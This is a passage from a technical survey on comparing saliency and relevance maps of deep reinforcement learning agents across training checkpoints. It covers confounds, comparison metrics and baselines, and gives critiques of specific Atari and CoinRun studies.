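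Neither Sixt and colleagues nor Huber, Limmer and André made this measurement. Huber, Limmer and André mention that the 2021 Pacman user study by Huber, Weitz and colleagues included randomised-weight tests of one LRP variant, the argmax rule, in which each unit passes all its relevance to a single input. Any two columns of the resulting matrix are either identical or orthogonal, so the theorem does not apply, and Sixt and colleagues left the rule out of their experiments. A good result for argmax would not carry over to α1β0. A useful safeguard for checkpoint studies that rely on α1β0 is to compare it with a method that does respond to the output layer, such as the gradient maps with which Beylier and colleagues repeat their main results.

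## How maps from different checkpoints are compared

Two checkpoints of one agent can give different saliency maps for four reasons:

- Training changed the weights, so the network responds differently to the same frame.
- The two agents played differently and reached different frames.
- The preferred action changed, so the maps explain different outputs.
- The program scaled the two maps differently for display.

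To find out how training changed the network, an experimenter has to isolate the change in the weights. This means giving both checkpoints the same frames, explaining the same output with the same method, and comparing the scores before any rescaling. If the method uses random numbers, those should match too. For example, SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of each frame, and Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies.

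### Fixed and fresh frames

A change of frame can alter a map even if the weights stay the same. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used one network to make perturbation maps of a Breakout frame and mirrored versions of it. The highlight around the tunnel was not mirrored along with the bricks, and its pattern and strength changed.

If each checkpoint plays its own games, the frames change throughout training. A weak Breakout agent loses the ball while the wall is still nearly complete, whereas a strong one clears much of it. The share of attribution on the bricks could fall simply because fewer bricks are left.

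Fixed frames avoid this problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded 2,000 frames of play by a fully trained network, took 500 from early in the game and 500 from late, and gave them to all 200 checkpoints. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared PPO agents' maps with human gaze in six Atari games, using 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play. Beylier and colleagues collected 60 inputs, three from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents, and kept 50. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pandev made Grad-CAM and LRP maps at five checkpoints of agents playing CoinRun, but does not say which frames the comparison used.

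The drawback is that a fixed frame may be unfamiliar to some checkpoints. An early Breakout agent has rarely or never seen a tunnel, so training has done little to shape its response to one. Late agents can also forget how to handle situations from early training. In the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues, fully trained agents failed to press "fire" to launch a new ball, an action they had learned early on but seldom needed later.

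Beylier and colleagues compared results from fixed and fresh frames in Breakout. The overall development and final profiles were similar, but the DQN and QR-DQN agents' figures for the ball and the bricks differed at around 1 million and 4 million steps. The choice of frames may therefore matter most for claims about the middle of training.

An experimenter can separate the two influences by running both checkpoints on both sets of frames. The numbers below are invented and show the ball's share of the attribution.

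| | Early agent's frames | Late agent's frames |
|---|---|---|
| Early weights | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Late weights | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When each agent is evaluated on its own frames, the ball's share rises by 0.30. The change in weights accounts for 0.20 of this rise on the early frames and 0.15 on the late frames. If these two figures differed greatly, no single number would accurately measure the effect of training.

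The choice of frames also affects the comparison. Beylier and colleagues use only frames in which every labelled object is present and none overlap, which excludes the moment when the ball touches the paddle. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a trained network's Q-values for different actions were nearly equal except when a falling ball reached a height at which the agent had to act. An average over all frames therefore mostly describes moments when the choice of action hardly matters. Reporting separately on the frames where it does matter would solve this.

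### Keeping the explained action fixed

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in a typical set-up such as DQN on Atari, an agent's preferred action changes in a large fraction of states within a few training updates. Maps that start from the highest Q-value, like those of Lapuschkin and colleagues, can therefore explain different actions even at neighbouring checkpoints.

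If two actions have nearly equal Q-values, their maps may also be nearly equal, and a switch in the chosen action between checkpoints may have little effect on the comparison. The switch matters more for a contrastive map. Suppose the ball contributes 0.4 to Q(right) − Q(left) and the paddle −0.2, so the agent moves right. At a later checkpoint the ball contributes only 0.1, the total is −0.1, and the agent moves left. A map of "chosen action minus the other" now shows −0.1 for the ball and 0.2 for the paddle. Both have changed sign, although the paddle's contribution to Q(right) − Q(left) is the same as before. A map of "right minus left" at both checkpoints shows only the ball's fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

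The control is to explain the same action, or the same difference between two actions, at every checkpoint. The later agent might never take that action in a given frame, so frames in which the same action scores highest at both checkpoints are worth reporting separately.

Explaining a hidden layer also prevents a switch of target. Beylier and colleagues check their LRP results against gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps that start from the 512-unit layer. A change in the preferred action does not by itself affect these maps. Changes in the output weights do not affect them either, so the maps cannot be used to check what the output layer learned.

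### Scaling

Suppose the raw scores for the ball and the paddle are 0.02 and 0.01 at an early checkpoint and 2.0 and 1.0 at a later one. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives 1 and 0.5 both times, so the two heatmaps look identical even though the scores grew a hundredfold.

Scaling can also make objects seem to fade when their raw scores haven't changed. If the scores for the ball and paddle stay at 2 and 1 but the score display rises from 0 to 10, the scaled values for the ball and paddle fall from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.1. Colour settings distort the maps further. In one set of figures, Lapuschkin and colleagues apply a gamma correction of 0.5 after normalising, which displays a score of 0.04 as 0.2. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) warn in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that contrast strongly affects how people perceive such maps, and that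 the brightest places dominate comparisons by eye.

Using one colour scale for all checkpoints solves the display problem, but early maps may be almost black, and larger scores at later checkpoints may reflect only higher Q-values. It is therefore best to save the raw scores and report their total alongside any normalised figures.

Guo and colleagues divide each map by its sum, so that it adds up to 1. This works if all the scores are positive. If positive scores add up to 5 and negative ones to −4.9, the total is 0.1, and dividing by it turns the two sums into 50 and −49. Taking absolute values first, as Beylier and colleagues do for the methods other than LRP, avoids this but treats evidence for and against an action alike. Division can also hide a change of sign. Under the α1β0 rule, when a Pong agent's Q-value rises from −1 to 1, every raw score can change from negative to positive while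 each object's share stays the same.

### Measures for whole maps

Several measures quantify the difference between two maps. In the table, P and Q are maps with no negative scores, each rescaled so that its scores sum to 1.

| Measure | Calculation | Identical maps |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | Rank the pixels of each map by score and correlate the ranks | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | Correlate the scores themselves | 1 |
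| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Compare the mean, variance and covariance of the scores in each small window, then average over windows | 1 |
| Top-pixel overlap | Find the k highest-scoring pixels of each map and divide the number in common by k | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ Q log(Q/P) | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence | Average the KL divergences of P and Q from their mean, (P + Q)/2 | 0 |

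Neither correlation changes if one map is multiplied by a positive constant. Rank correlation gives every pixel equal weight, which is a weakness because most pixels are background. Suppose the ten pixels of the ball fall from the highest ranks to the lowest and the other 7,046 pixels of an 84 × 84 map keep their order. The rank correlation is still 0.99, even though the ball has gone from the most important object to the least. Large blank areas raise SSIM in a similar way.

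Top-pixel overlap would detect the ball's fall, but it depends on the choice of k. It also doesn't measure how far a highlight moves, so the overlap can drop from 1 to 0 when a highlight of ten pixels shifts a few pixels sideways. The earth mover's distance, which Bylinskii and colleagues also describe, is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. It would be small for this shift, but it takes much more computation.

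KL divergence is asymmetric, so the result depends on which checkpoint supplies Q. It is also very sensitive to zeros in P. If Q gives an object 0.1 and P gives it 0.001, that object adds about 0.46 to the divergence. If P gives it zero, the formula needs a small constant to avoid division by zero. With the constant Guo and colleagues use (about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), the object adds about 3.4. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) notes that KL penalises very sparse maps. An increase in KL during training may therefore mean only that the maps became sparser.

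In a test by Bylinskii and colleagues, which map ranked higher depended on the measure. They compared each photograph's human gaze map with a gaze map from a different photograph and with a chance map. The gaze map from the other photograph scored better on Pearson correlation (0.20 against 0) but worse on KL divergence (6.12 against 2.09, where lower is better).

Guo and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it is asymmetric. With human gaze as Q, it penalizes an agent only slightly for highlighting places where people did not look. This suits comparisons with gaze because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it. In a comparison of two checkpoints, neither map is the reference, so a symmetric measure is usually better. JS divergence is symmetric, stays finite when one map has zeros, and ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms.

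Coverage measures how widely a map spreads, usually as the percentage of the screen that scores above a threshold. Because it does not compare maps directly, two maps can have equal coverage and highlight entirely different objects. Pandev reports Grad-CAM coverage from 28.1% to 37.6% for five agents but gives no threshold. The paper also names an "attention change rate" without a formula, so other researchers cannot reproduce either measure exactly.

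### Measures for objects

Most claims about checkpoints concern objects such as the ball, so researchers often add up the scores within labelled regions. The object share, which Beylier and colleagues use, compares an object only with the other labelled objects:

object share = relevance on the object / relevance on all labelled objects

Lapuschkin and colleagues instead compare the mean relevance of an object's pixels with the mean for the frame:

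relative relevance = (relevance on the object / relevance in the frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

Suppose an 84 × 84 Breakout frame (7,056 pixels) has 0.6 of its relevance on 1,000 brick pixels, 0.2 on 10 ball pixels, and the remaining 0.2 on the background.

| Region | Pixels | Part of all relevance | Object share | Relative relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
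| Ball | 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 141 |
| Background | 6,046 | 0.2 | not counted | 0.23 |

The bricks have three times as much total relevance as the ball, but the ball has higher relative relevance, by about 141 to 4. The object share is the fraction of the labelled objects' relevance that lies on the bricks, and the relative relevance measures how concentrated the relevance is on each object.

A large object can have a high object share simply because of its area. If the relevance were spread evenly over the screen, the bricks' share would be 0.99, so their share of 0.75 is less than their area would predict. Relative relevance corrects for area, but for a small object it depends heavily on where the outline is drawn. Lapuschkin and colleagues add two pixels of padding on each side of the ball. If the ball in the example measures 2 × 5 pixels and the padding holds no relevance, the padding enlarges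 its region from 10 to 54 pixels and lowers its relative relevance from 141 to 26.

The object share leaves out the background, so it can stay constant while attribution moves from the objects to the background. In custom Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation methods placed more than 60% of their attribution on the background, while LRP placed more on the objects. Reporting the background's share of the whole map alongside the object shares would reveal such a difference.

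Shares add up to 1, so one object's share can rise simply because the raw relevance on another object fell. If the raw relevance on the bricks drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and the ball stays at 0.2, the ball's share rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

The result also depends on whether relevance is converted to shares before or after averaging over frames. Suppose the ball and bricks each have relevance 1 in one frame, while in another the ball has 2 and the bricks have 18. Averaging the ball's two shares, 0.5 and 0.1, gives 0.30, but adding up the raw relevance first gives 3 out of 22, or 0.14. The published formula of Beylier and colleagues averages relevance over frames without first dividing by each frame's total, so frames with larger outputs count for more. Lapuschkin and colleagues divide within each frame.

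Finally, the labels may be wrong. Beylier and colleagues deliberately mislabelled objects in a simulated driving task and measured the effect with the JS distance, the square root of the JS divergence. Removing an object changed the profile most when there were a few large objects, but swapping labels had more effect with the finest division into parts.

### Baselines for a claim of change

An untrained network can already produce a sensible-looking map. Guo and colleagues found that the correlation between agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after, so more than half of the final agreement was present before the agents had learned anything. The untrained networks responded to visually prominent features. To measure the influence of these features, Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' maps with a motion model and with a model based on colour, orientation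 and intensity.

An object's size affects its share of the relevance before training begins. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in custom Pong, the ball's share in untrained agents was substantially larger. Evidence of learning therefore comes from the change in an object's share relative to the untrained agent.

The best starting point for comparison is the same run's initial network, because traces of it can persist in later checkpoints. In *Dex* (2017), agents continued training from saved weights in a new environment. Their gradient maps resembled those of the saved network more than those of agents trained only in the new environment. A network with fully random weights, as at the end of a randomised-weight test, gives the limiting case, a map produced without any learning.

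Training runs with different random seeds show how much maps vary by chance. Guo and colleagues trained five agents per game and found an average correlation of 0.924 between their final maps. They give a margin of 0.001 based on 6,000 comparisons. However, frames from the same training run are not independent, and the comparisons came from only 30 agents, so the margin is a poor guide to how much new agents would vary.

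Averaging the runs can also misrepresent how a change happened. If six agents each shift abruptly from the ball to the bricks, but at different times, the average shows a gradual shift that none of them made. Lapuschkin and colleagues plot each of their six runs as well as the mean.

Closely spaced checkpoints show how much a map fluctuates within a run. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update on a small batch of states can unexpectedly change a network's outputs for other states. If the ball's share often moves by 0.10 within a few hundred updates, a difference of 0.15 between two distant checkpoints is weak evidence of a trend. Regular checkpoints like those of Lapuschkin and colleagues may be too far apart to measure this fluctuation, because 100,000 updates can include real learning, so a few extra checkpoints close together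 would give a better estimate.

A second attribution method can reveal errors that are specific to the first. In custom Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation methods put more attribution on the agent's score display than LRP did. They suggest that attribution in these blurrier maps spills from the paddle onto the display when the paddle is near the top wall. Agreement between methods is more convincing if they work differently, since methods with the same weakness can make the same mistake.

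### Controls and remaining doubts

| Possible cause of a difference | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Vary only the checkpoint | The agent's behaviour may not depend on what the map highlights |
| Different frames | Use the same frames, or give both agents' frames to both checkpoints | Some frames may be unfamiliar to one checkpoint |
| Different preferred action | Explain the same action or difference throughout | One checkpoint might never take that action |
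| Different scaling | Compare raw scores and use one colour scale | Larger scores may only reflect larger outputs |
| Size or contrast of objects | Compare with the run's untrained network and report relative relevance | Results depend on how the objects are outlined |
| Chance variation in training | Compare several seeds and closely spaced checkpoints | A few runs may miss rare outcomes |
| Error specific to one method | Repeat with a method that works differently | Both methods may share a weakness |

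## Maps of agents observed at successive checkpoints

Weitkamp and colleagues compared maps from two stages of training by eye. Five other studies have looked at maps from several stages of training, or from a network saved very early. Four, from 2018 to 2020, used Atari games, and the fifth, from 2025, applied both Grad-CAM and LRP to agents in a platform game. In all five, the researchers recorded how the maps looked as training went on, but they did not change the game to test whether the agents behaved as the maps suggested.

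### Separate maps for actor and critic

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues trained A3C agents on Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong for 40 million frames and saved them every 10 million. They made blur maps for each saved agent on frames from games that the fully trained agents had played.

In Breakout, the early maps had no clear focus. Later, the actor's maps centred on the ball and paddle, while the critic's maps highlighted the upper left corner, where the trained agent dug its tunnel. In Space Invaders, the half-trained agents' maps highlighted the shield in front of the ship, and Greydanus and colleagues infer that these agents fired upwards without aiming. The later maps highlighted targets, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen. The Pong maps shifted only slightly, towards the ball.

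The actor and critic share every layer except the last, so their maps can differ only because of their output weights. But Huber and colleagues found with DQN agents that the method's maps of policies can depend little on the output layer. The changes in the actor's maps may therefore mostly reflect what the shared layers learned to detect. The critic has a single output, so this problem probably affects its maps less.

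The comparison consists of example frames, so what it shows can depend on which frames are chosen. In one game of Breakout, the trained agent's critic was barely active at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and kept doing so for the next 70 frames. A frame from just before this change would have suggested that the agent had learned nothing about tunnels. Similarly, the trained Pong agent's maps barely highlighted the ball as it approached but centred on it after the winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the result. Whether training on Pong seems to shift the maps towards the ball could therefore depend on the frame chosen.

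Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to look for faults in weak agents. For several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, the maps followed the corridors the agents had cleared of dots, but not Pac-Man or the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that agents received zero reward instead of a penalty when a ghost caught them. The missing penalty may explain the maps, although being caught still reduces the points an agent can earn later. Retraining with a penalty would have tested this explanation.

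### From ball to paddle to tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) measured the relative relevance of the ball, paddle and tunnel at every checkpoint of their six Breakout runs, instead of using example frames. They call the interval between two checkpoints an epoch. Relevance on the ball rose first, and relevance on the paddle a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel began to climb after about 40 epochs and levelled off at around epoch 80.

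Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the order by how far ahead each object affects the score. The ball's position and direction are enough to predict an imminent point or a lost ball, even for an agent that can't yet control the paddle. The paddle matters because it keeps the ball in play for later points, and a tunnel affects the score later still. This explanation is reasonable, but the curves also depend on how the objects are defined. The paddle was counted only when its padded outline did not overlap the ball's. In maps of a trained agent, the paddle received strong relevance only briefly, as the falling ball came close, so this rule may exclude some of the frames in which the paddle matters most.

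The curves also suggest that the convolutional filters learned to detect the ball and paddle before the dense layers learned to choose actions based on them, because relevance settled on these objects before the agents could play even moderately well. This is weak evidence, since the α1β0 rule may carry little information from the dense layers. A more direct test would freeze the filters of an early checkpoint and retrain only the dense layers. If the agent soon played well, the filters must already have been good enough.

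Another of their measurements needs no attribution. For each frame, they calculated the relative spread of the Q-values:

Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

If the best action has a Q-value of 10, Δq is 0.02 when the worst has 9.8 and 0.4 when the worst has 6. After two epochs, Δq fluctuated with no clear pattern, and after 20, distinct peaks had appeared. After 200 epochs, the peaks occurred only when the agent had to act on a falling ball. The network had therefore learned when its choice mattered, a conclusion that does not depend on what the heatmaps show about where it found the information.

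The tunnel curve is harder to interpret. The trained agents dug tunnels, as Mnih and colleagues had also observed, but the plot shows only relevance, not how many tunnels the agents dug at each checkpoint. The rise in relevance could have led to the digging or resulted from it. An agent may come to value tunnels and then start digging them, or it may break through the wall by accident, collect many points as the ball bounces behind the bricks, and only then learn that an open tunnel predicts a high score.

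### Network depth and replay memory

In their appendix, Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other networks, the 2013 DQN design and a "Small" network that connects the last convolutional layer directly to the outputs. The numbers of weights in the table are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Hidden dense units | Weights | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
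|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 512 | 1.69 million | Early | Rises from about epoch 40 |
| 2013 design | 2 | 256 | 0.68 million | About 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages, to a higher level |
| Small | 3 | none | 0.09 million | Very early | Does not become relevant |

They take this to mean that a third convolutional layer helps a network recognize objects sooner and that the Small network's lack of a hidden dense layer limits its strategy. However, the networks differ in more than depth. The 2013 design has half as many filters per layer as the standard network, and the Small network has about a nineteenth of the standard network's weights. The Small agent also missed one ball in four, so it may rarely have kept a ball in play long enough to benefit from a tunnel. The caption to their plot first states that all three networks shifted towards tunnel-building, but then excludes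 the Small one.

The replay memory experiment is cleaner because it varies only one setting. When the memory held 50,000 time steps instead of the usual 1 million, relevance on the tunnel began to rise earlier, but it rose more gradually and ended lower. When the memory held 5 million, relevance rose later, more abruptly and to a higher level. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that a large memory stays full of clumsy early games for a long time, while a small one cannot hold enough skilled play.

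The difference between the curves suggests memory size affected when the maps changed, although the appendix does not give the number of runs per setting. The explanation for this effect is still a guess. Deleting the early games from a large memory would test it, because the tunnel should then gain relevance sooner if the explanation is right.

### The Pinball agent's change of target

The LRP maps of a Video Pinball agent that never used the flippers changed within a single game. At first, they highlighted the ball and a pipe at the top right. The agent nudged the ball through this pipe exactly four times, which earns an extra ball, and the maps highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that changed with each pass. After the fourth pass, the screen flashed white, and the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left. The agent then sent the ball through that pipe repeatedly.

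Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the agent used the icons to track its progress. The change of pipe is visible in the game, but they infer the role of the icons from the map. This inference is plausible because a network with no memory beyond its last four frames needs something on the screen to show that the fourth pass is over. Once the ball had reached the left side, though, its position could also have shown this.

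They also report that the maps no longer highlighted the flippers "after extensive training", which implies that earlier maps did. They give no curve for the flippers like the one for the Breakout tunnel, so it isn't clear when the change happened or how large it was.

### Maps as an early sign of learning

Rosynski and colleagues (2020) asked how soon a map can show a developer that a network is learning. They saved a Seaquest agent after 325 episodes, or about 250,000 steps, when 75% of its actions were still random. Its Grad-CAM maps already showed objects, though often inverted. The clearest maps came from G1Grad-CAM, the researchers' own variant, which uses the backward pass of Guided Backpropagation. These maps highlighted the fish, the agent's submarine and the number of lives. The scores showed no sign of learning until about episode 1,500, so the researchers claim that G1Grad-CAM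 can detect learning up to five times faster than the scores can.

This claim rests on one early network, judged by eye, with no map from before training for comparison. An untrained network can also highlight conspicuous objects, so the fish might have stood out at episode 0. The score was also a poor measure of any learning, because the agent was choosing most of its actions at random to explore. A few test games without the random actions might have shown progress much earlier.

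A fully trained agent of the same kind was the best in the study after 5,300 episodes and about 13 million steps, but G1Grad-CAM highlighted nothing in an entire video of it. A developer who treated highlights as a sign of learning would have concluded that the agent had forgotten what it had learned.

The debugging cases are more convincing because the researchers could check the code. One Seaquest agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as much as a comparable agent, so its score gave no reason for suspicion. Its Guided Backpropagation maps looked normal for the action-advantage branch but strong and chaotic for the state-value branch. The researchers then found a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in the step that merges the branches. They also found that an A3C agent was failing to learn because a pair of layers passed back no gradient, and replacing those layers solved the problem.

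These cases show that gradients can help locate faults in a network, but not that a heatmap gives the reasons for an action. Simply printing the gradients would have exposed the second fault. Most of the evidence comes from Guided Backpropagation, which fails randomised-weight tests on image classifiers. Rosynski and colleagues argue that this criticism does not apply to reinforcement learning, but they list no randomised-weight test among their experiments.

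They also predicted from its maps that one Seaquest agent would fail if fish began to swim diagonally. The agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot at whatever appeared to its left or right, and fish at other depths had hardly any weight in its maps. The prediction is probably right, but they did not test it, and the agent's habit of staying at one depth suggests the same prediction without a map.

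### Agents' maps and human gaze

Guo and colleagues (2020) compared the blur maps of PPO agents at ten points in training with predictions of human gaze. The predictions came from a network trained on the gaze of expert players, who played a slowed-down version of the games so that they had time to look and decide. For each frame, the network predicted where a person would look. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze, so they were an imperfect substitute for it.

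The maps became more similar to predicted gaze during training, and tended to be more similar at checkpoints with higher game scores. The table shows how game score correlated, across the ten checkpoints, with the maps' similarity to predicted gaze and to the two comparison models, one of movement and one of visual prominence.

| Game | Human gaze | Movement | Visual prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
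| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | undefined | undefined | undefined |

In Frostbite and Seaquest, the maps clearly match gaze better than movement. In Breakout, they match both almost equally, which makes sense because the ball and paddle are what move. A "more human-like" map in that game may therefore be little more than one that is more concentrated on moving objects.

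Guo and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that small changes in similarity to human gaze reliably predict changes in performance. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across ten checkpoints, even if neither affects the other. A better test would compare the changes from one checkpoint to the next, or different runs at the same checkpoint. Guo and colleagues also report that the correlations are significant in all games, but when they measured similarity by KL divergence, Breakout (p = 0.054) and Frostbite (p = 0.056) narrowly missed significance.

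The overall trend varied by game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps became less like human gaze before they became more like it. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, similarity dipped at the end because the agents' maps also began to highlight the starting point. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps came to resemble gaze more closely even though the agents never scored a point. The table has no correlations for that game because of this lack of scores.

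Similarity to human gaze also rises in some situations where agents fail. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. Compared with ordinary frames, the maps for these frames were more similar to human gaze in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, but less similar in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers interpret the higher similarity as good perception followed by a bad decision, and the lower similarity as a failure of perception. But the frames also differ in content. When a ghost is about to catch Ms. Pac-Man, the two most important objects are next to each other, so maps from almost any source may agree more.

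They also trained agents with different discount factors. In Breakout, the maps focused on the ball when γ was 0.9 and on the number of remaining lives when it was 0.9999. This fits the idea that agents with a higher γ depend more on information about the distant future. However, the maps came from the actor, and the method does not measure whether a change in the logits alters the chosen action, so the lives display may have had little effect on how the agents moved.

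Guo and colleagues recommend using such maps to form falsifiable hypotheses and then testing these by manipulating the state of the game.

### Grad-CAM and LRP on five CoinRun agents

Pandev (2025) applied Grad-CAM and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to training checkpoints of five agents playing CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Two of the agents, DQN and PPO, learned from the game's reward alone. The others also received a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The third used the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent when the module predicts the next state badly. The fourth used Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards an agent when a trained network fails to reproduce the output of a fixed random network, as tends to happen on new frames. The fifth combined RND with PPO and a transformer, a network that weighs parts of its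 input against each other.

Pandev made maps after 0, 100,000, 500,000, 800,000 and 995,000 steps, and reports these figures:

| Agent | Curiosity reward | Grad-CAM coverage | Entropy of the agent's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | yes | 37.6% | 4.91 |
| Transformer-RND | yes | 35.2% | 4.67 |
| RND | yes | 33.0% | 4.38 |
| PPO | no | 31.5% | 4.01 |
| DQN | no | 28.1% | 3.73 |

Pandev concludes that curiosity gives agents broader and more dynamic attention. He reports that the ICM agent's maps gradually settled on platform edges and collectible items, while the DQN agent's maps stayed noisy and often highlighted the wrong places.

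The coverage figures do not measure this development, because each agent has only one and its checkpoint is not given. They also fit poorly with the descriptions. Pandev calls DQN's maps "narrower" in the introduction but "diffuse" and "broad" in the results, although DQN has the lowest coverage. ICM's maps supposedly became more precise, yet they cover the largest area. Both descriptions of DQN could be true if its maps consisted of small spots scattered over the screen, but a single patch of the same total size would have the same coverage.

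The ranking could also depend on the unstated threshold for counting a pixel as covered. For example, one ten-cell map might have one cell at 1 and four at 0.6, while another has two cells at 1, with all other cells at 0 in both. At a threshold of 0.5, the first map covers 50% and the second 20%. At 0.8, the first covers 10% and the second still 20%.

The size of the Grad-CAM grid also affects how to interpret the differences between agents. The frames were 64 × 64 pixels, which the standard Atari layers would reduce to a grid of 4 × 4 cells. If the agents used those layers, the gap of 9.5 percentage points between ICM and DQN would amount to about one and a half of the 16 cells. Pandev does not state which layer the Grad-CAM maps came from, or whether it was comparable in all five agents.

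Pandev also reports higher attention change rates for PPO and Transformer-RND, but does not define this measure or give values for it. The discussion section says Transformer-RND has the "lowest attention spread", but the results table does not include this quantity, and the claim seems to conflict with the agent's wide coverage.

Using both Grad-CAM and LRP could have provided a useful cross-check, but Pandev shows the LRP maps only as pictures and does not measure whether the two methods agree. Pandev also does not name the propagation rule or the output that the LRP maps explain. The missing rule is especially important for the transformer agent, because transformer layers multiply activations by one another, and the usual LRP rules for weighted sums do not specify how to divide relevance between the factors.

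Even if the maps differed as described, curiosity might not be the cause. The paper does not report how many times each agent was trained, so chance could explain some of the differences. It also does not specify which learning algorithm the ICM and RND agents used, so it is unclear whether any pair of agents differed only in the curiosity reward. DQN's score stayed low and flat, and its maps may have changed little because it learned little. Coverage figures for the untrained networks would have helped to check this.

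Pandev's agents also trained for only 1 million steps, on 10 levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes the benchmark that includes CoinRun, recommends 25 million steps and 200 levels for experiments on the easy setting. Even the last checkpoint therefore comes from what would normally be early training.

As further support, Pandev used a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. Its reconstructions were sharper for ICM's frames than for DQN's, which Pandev takes as a sign of better internal representations. But the autoencoder was separate from the agents and learned only from the frames they had visited, so its results describe those frames rather than what the policy networks represented.

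Pandev made no interventions, such as moving or hiding platform edges and collectible items. If ICM's policy had come to depend on these features, such changes should affect its actions more at 995,000 steps than at 100,000, and more than they affect DQN's actions.

### Several causes for one change

Observing maps at successive checkpoints can establish that they changed but only suggest why. In Breakout, relevance per pixel on the cleared edge columns rose between about epochs 40 and 80, as measured with a particular set of LRP rules on a fixed set of frames. Several causes could produce that rise, and each leads to a different prediction.

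| Possible cause | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| The agent learned to aim at the tunnel | Filling in a half-dug tunnel changes where the agent sends the ball |
| The agent learned that an open tunnel means more points | Filling it in lowers all the Q-values but hardly affects the next move |
| The network responds to the bricks beside the gap | Changing those bricks matters as much as filling in the gap |
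| The first layer's filters changed how relevance spreads | The rise shrinks or disappears under the flat rule |

More checkpoints would show more precisely when the rise occurred, but they would not distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires changing the frame, the attribution rule or the training conditions. Beylier and colleagues took the last approach, comparing agents trained under controlled conditions and relating differences in the agents' maps to behaviour.

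## Controlled comparisons of training runs, joined to behaviour

Beylier and colleagues trained groups of agents that differed in a chosen respect, such as the learning algorithm or the reward, and tracked how relevance was divided among objects for each group. They then checked whether agents with different divisions of relevance also behaved differently. They released the study in November 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Three of them, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, had already tried the approach on a smaller scale in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), which used measures called ATOMs to follow agents learning three versions of Pong.

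### From relevance maps to an attention profile

The 2025 study summarises each checkpoint by an "attention profile", which lists the object shares. For Atari and Pong agents, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take 50 fixed frames in which every pixel of the ball, paddle and other chosen objects has a label.
2. For each frame, use LRP to select the smallest set of hidden units that holds at least 90% of the output's relevance.
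3. For each of these units, start LRP again with a relevance of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others, and continue down to the pixels. The α1β0 rule applies in every layer except the first, which uses the w² rule.
4. Add up each object's pixels on each unit's map, multiply by the unit's relevance from step 2, sum over the units and average over the frames.

In symbols, the profile value of object o is

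h(o) = (1/50) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over the frames and k over the units kept for that frame. Rₖ(x) is the unit's relevance to the output, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of the unit's own map that falls on the object.

Suppose three hidden units have relevance 6, 3 and 1 in one frame. The first two hold 90% of the total, so the third is excluded. The first unit's map puts 0.5 on the ball and 0.2 on the bricks, and the second unit's puts 0.1 on the ball and 0.6 on the bricks. Weighting each map by its unit's relevance gives the ball a value of 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3 and the bricks a value of 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.0. If these are the only labelled objects, their shares are 52% and 48%.

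Beylier and colleagues varied the threshold between 10% and 100% and the number of frames between 5 and 200. The number of frames affected the values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few frames.

The choice of target output is more of a concern. In the published formula, LRP starts from the network's whole output, not from the score of the chosen action. This output consists of Q-values for a DQN agent and logits for an actor-critic agent, so a difference in LRP results between the two kinds of agent could arise partly because their outputs mean different things.

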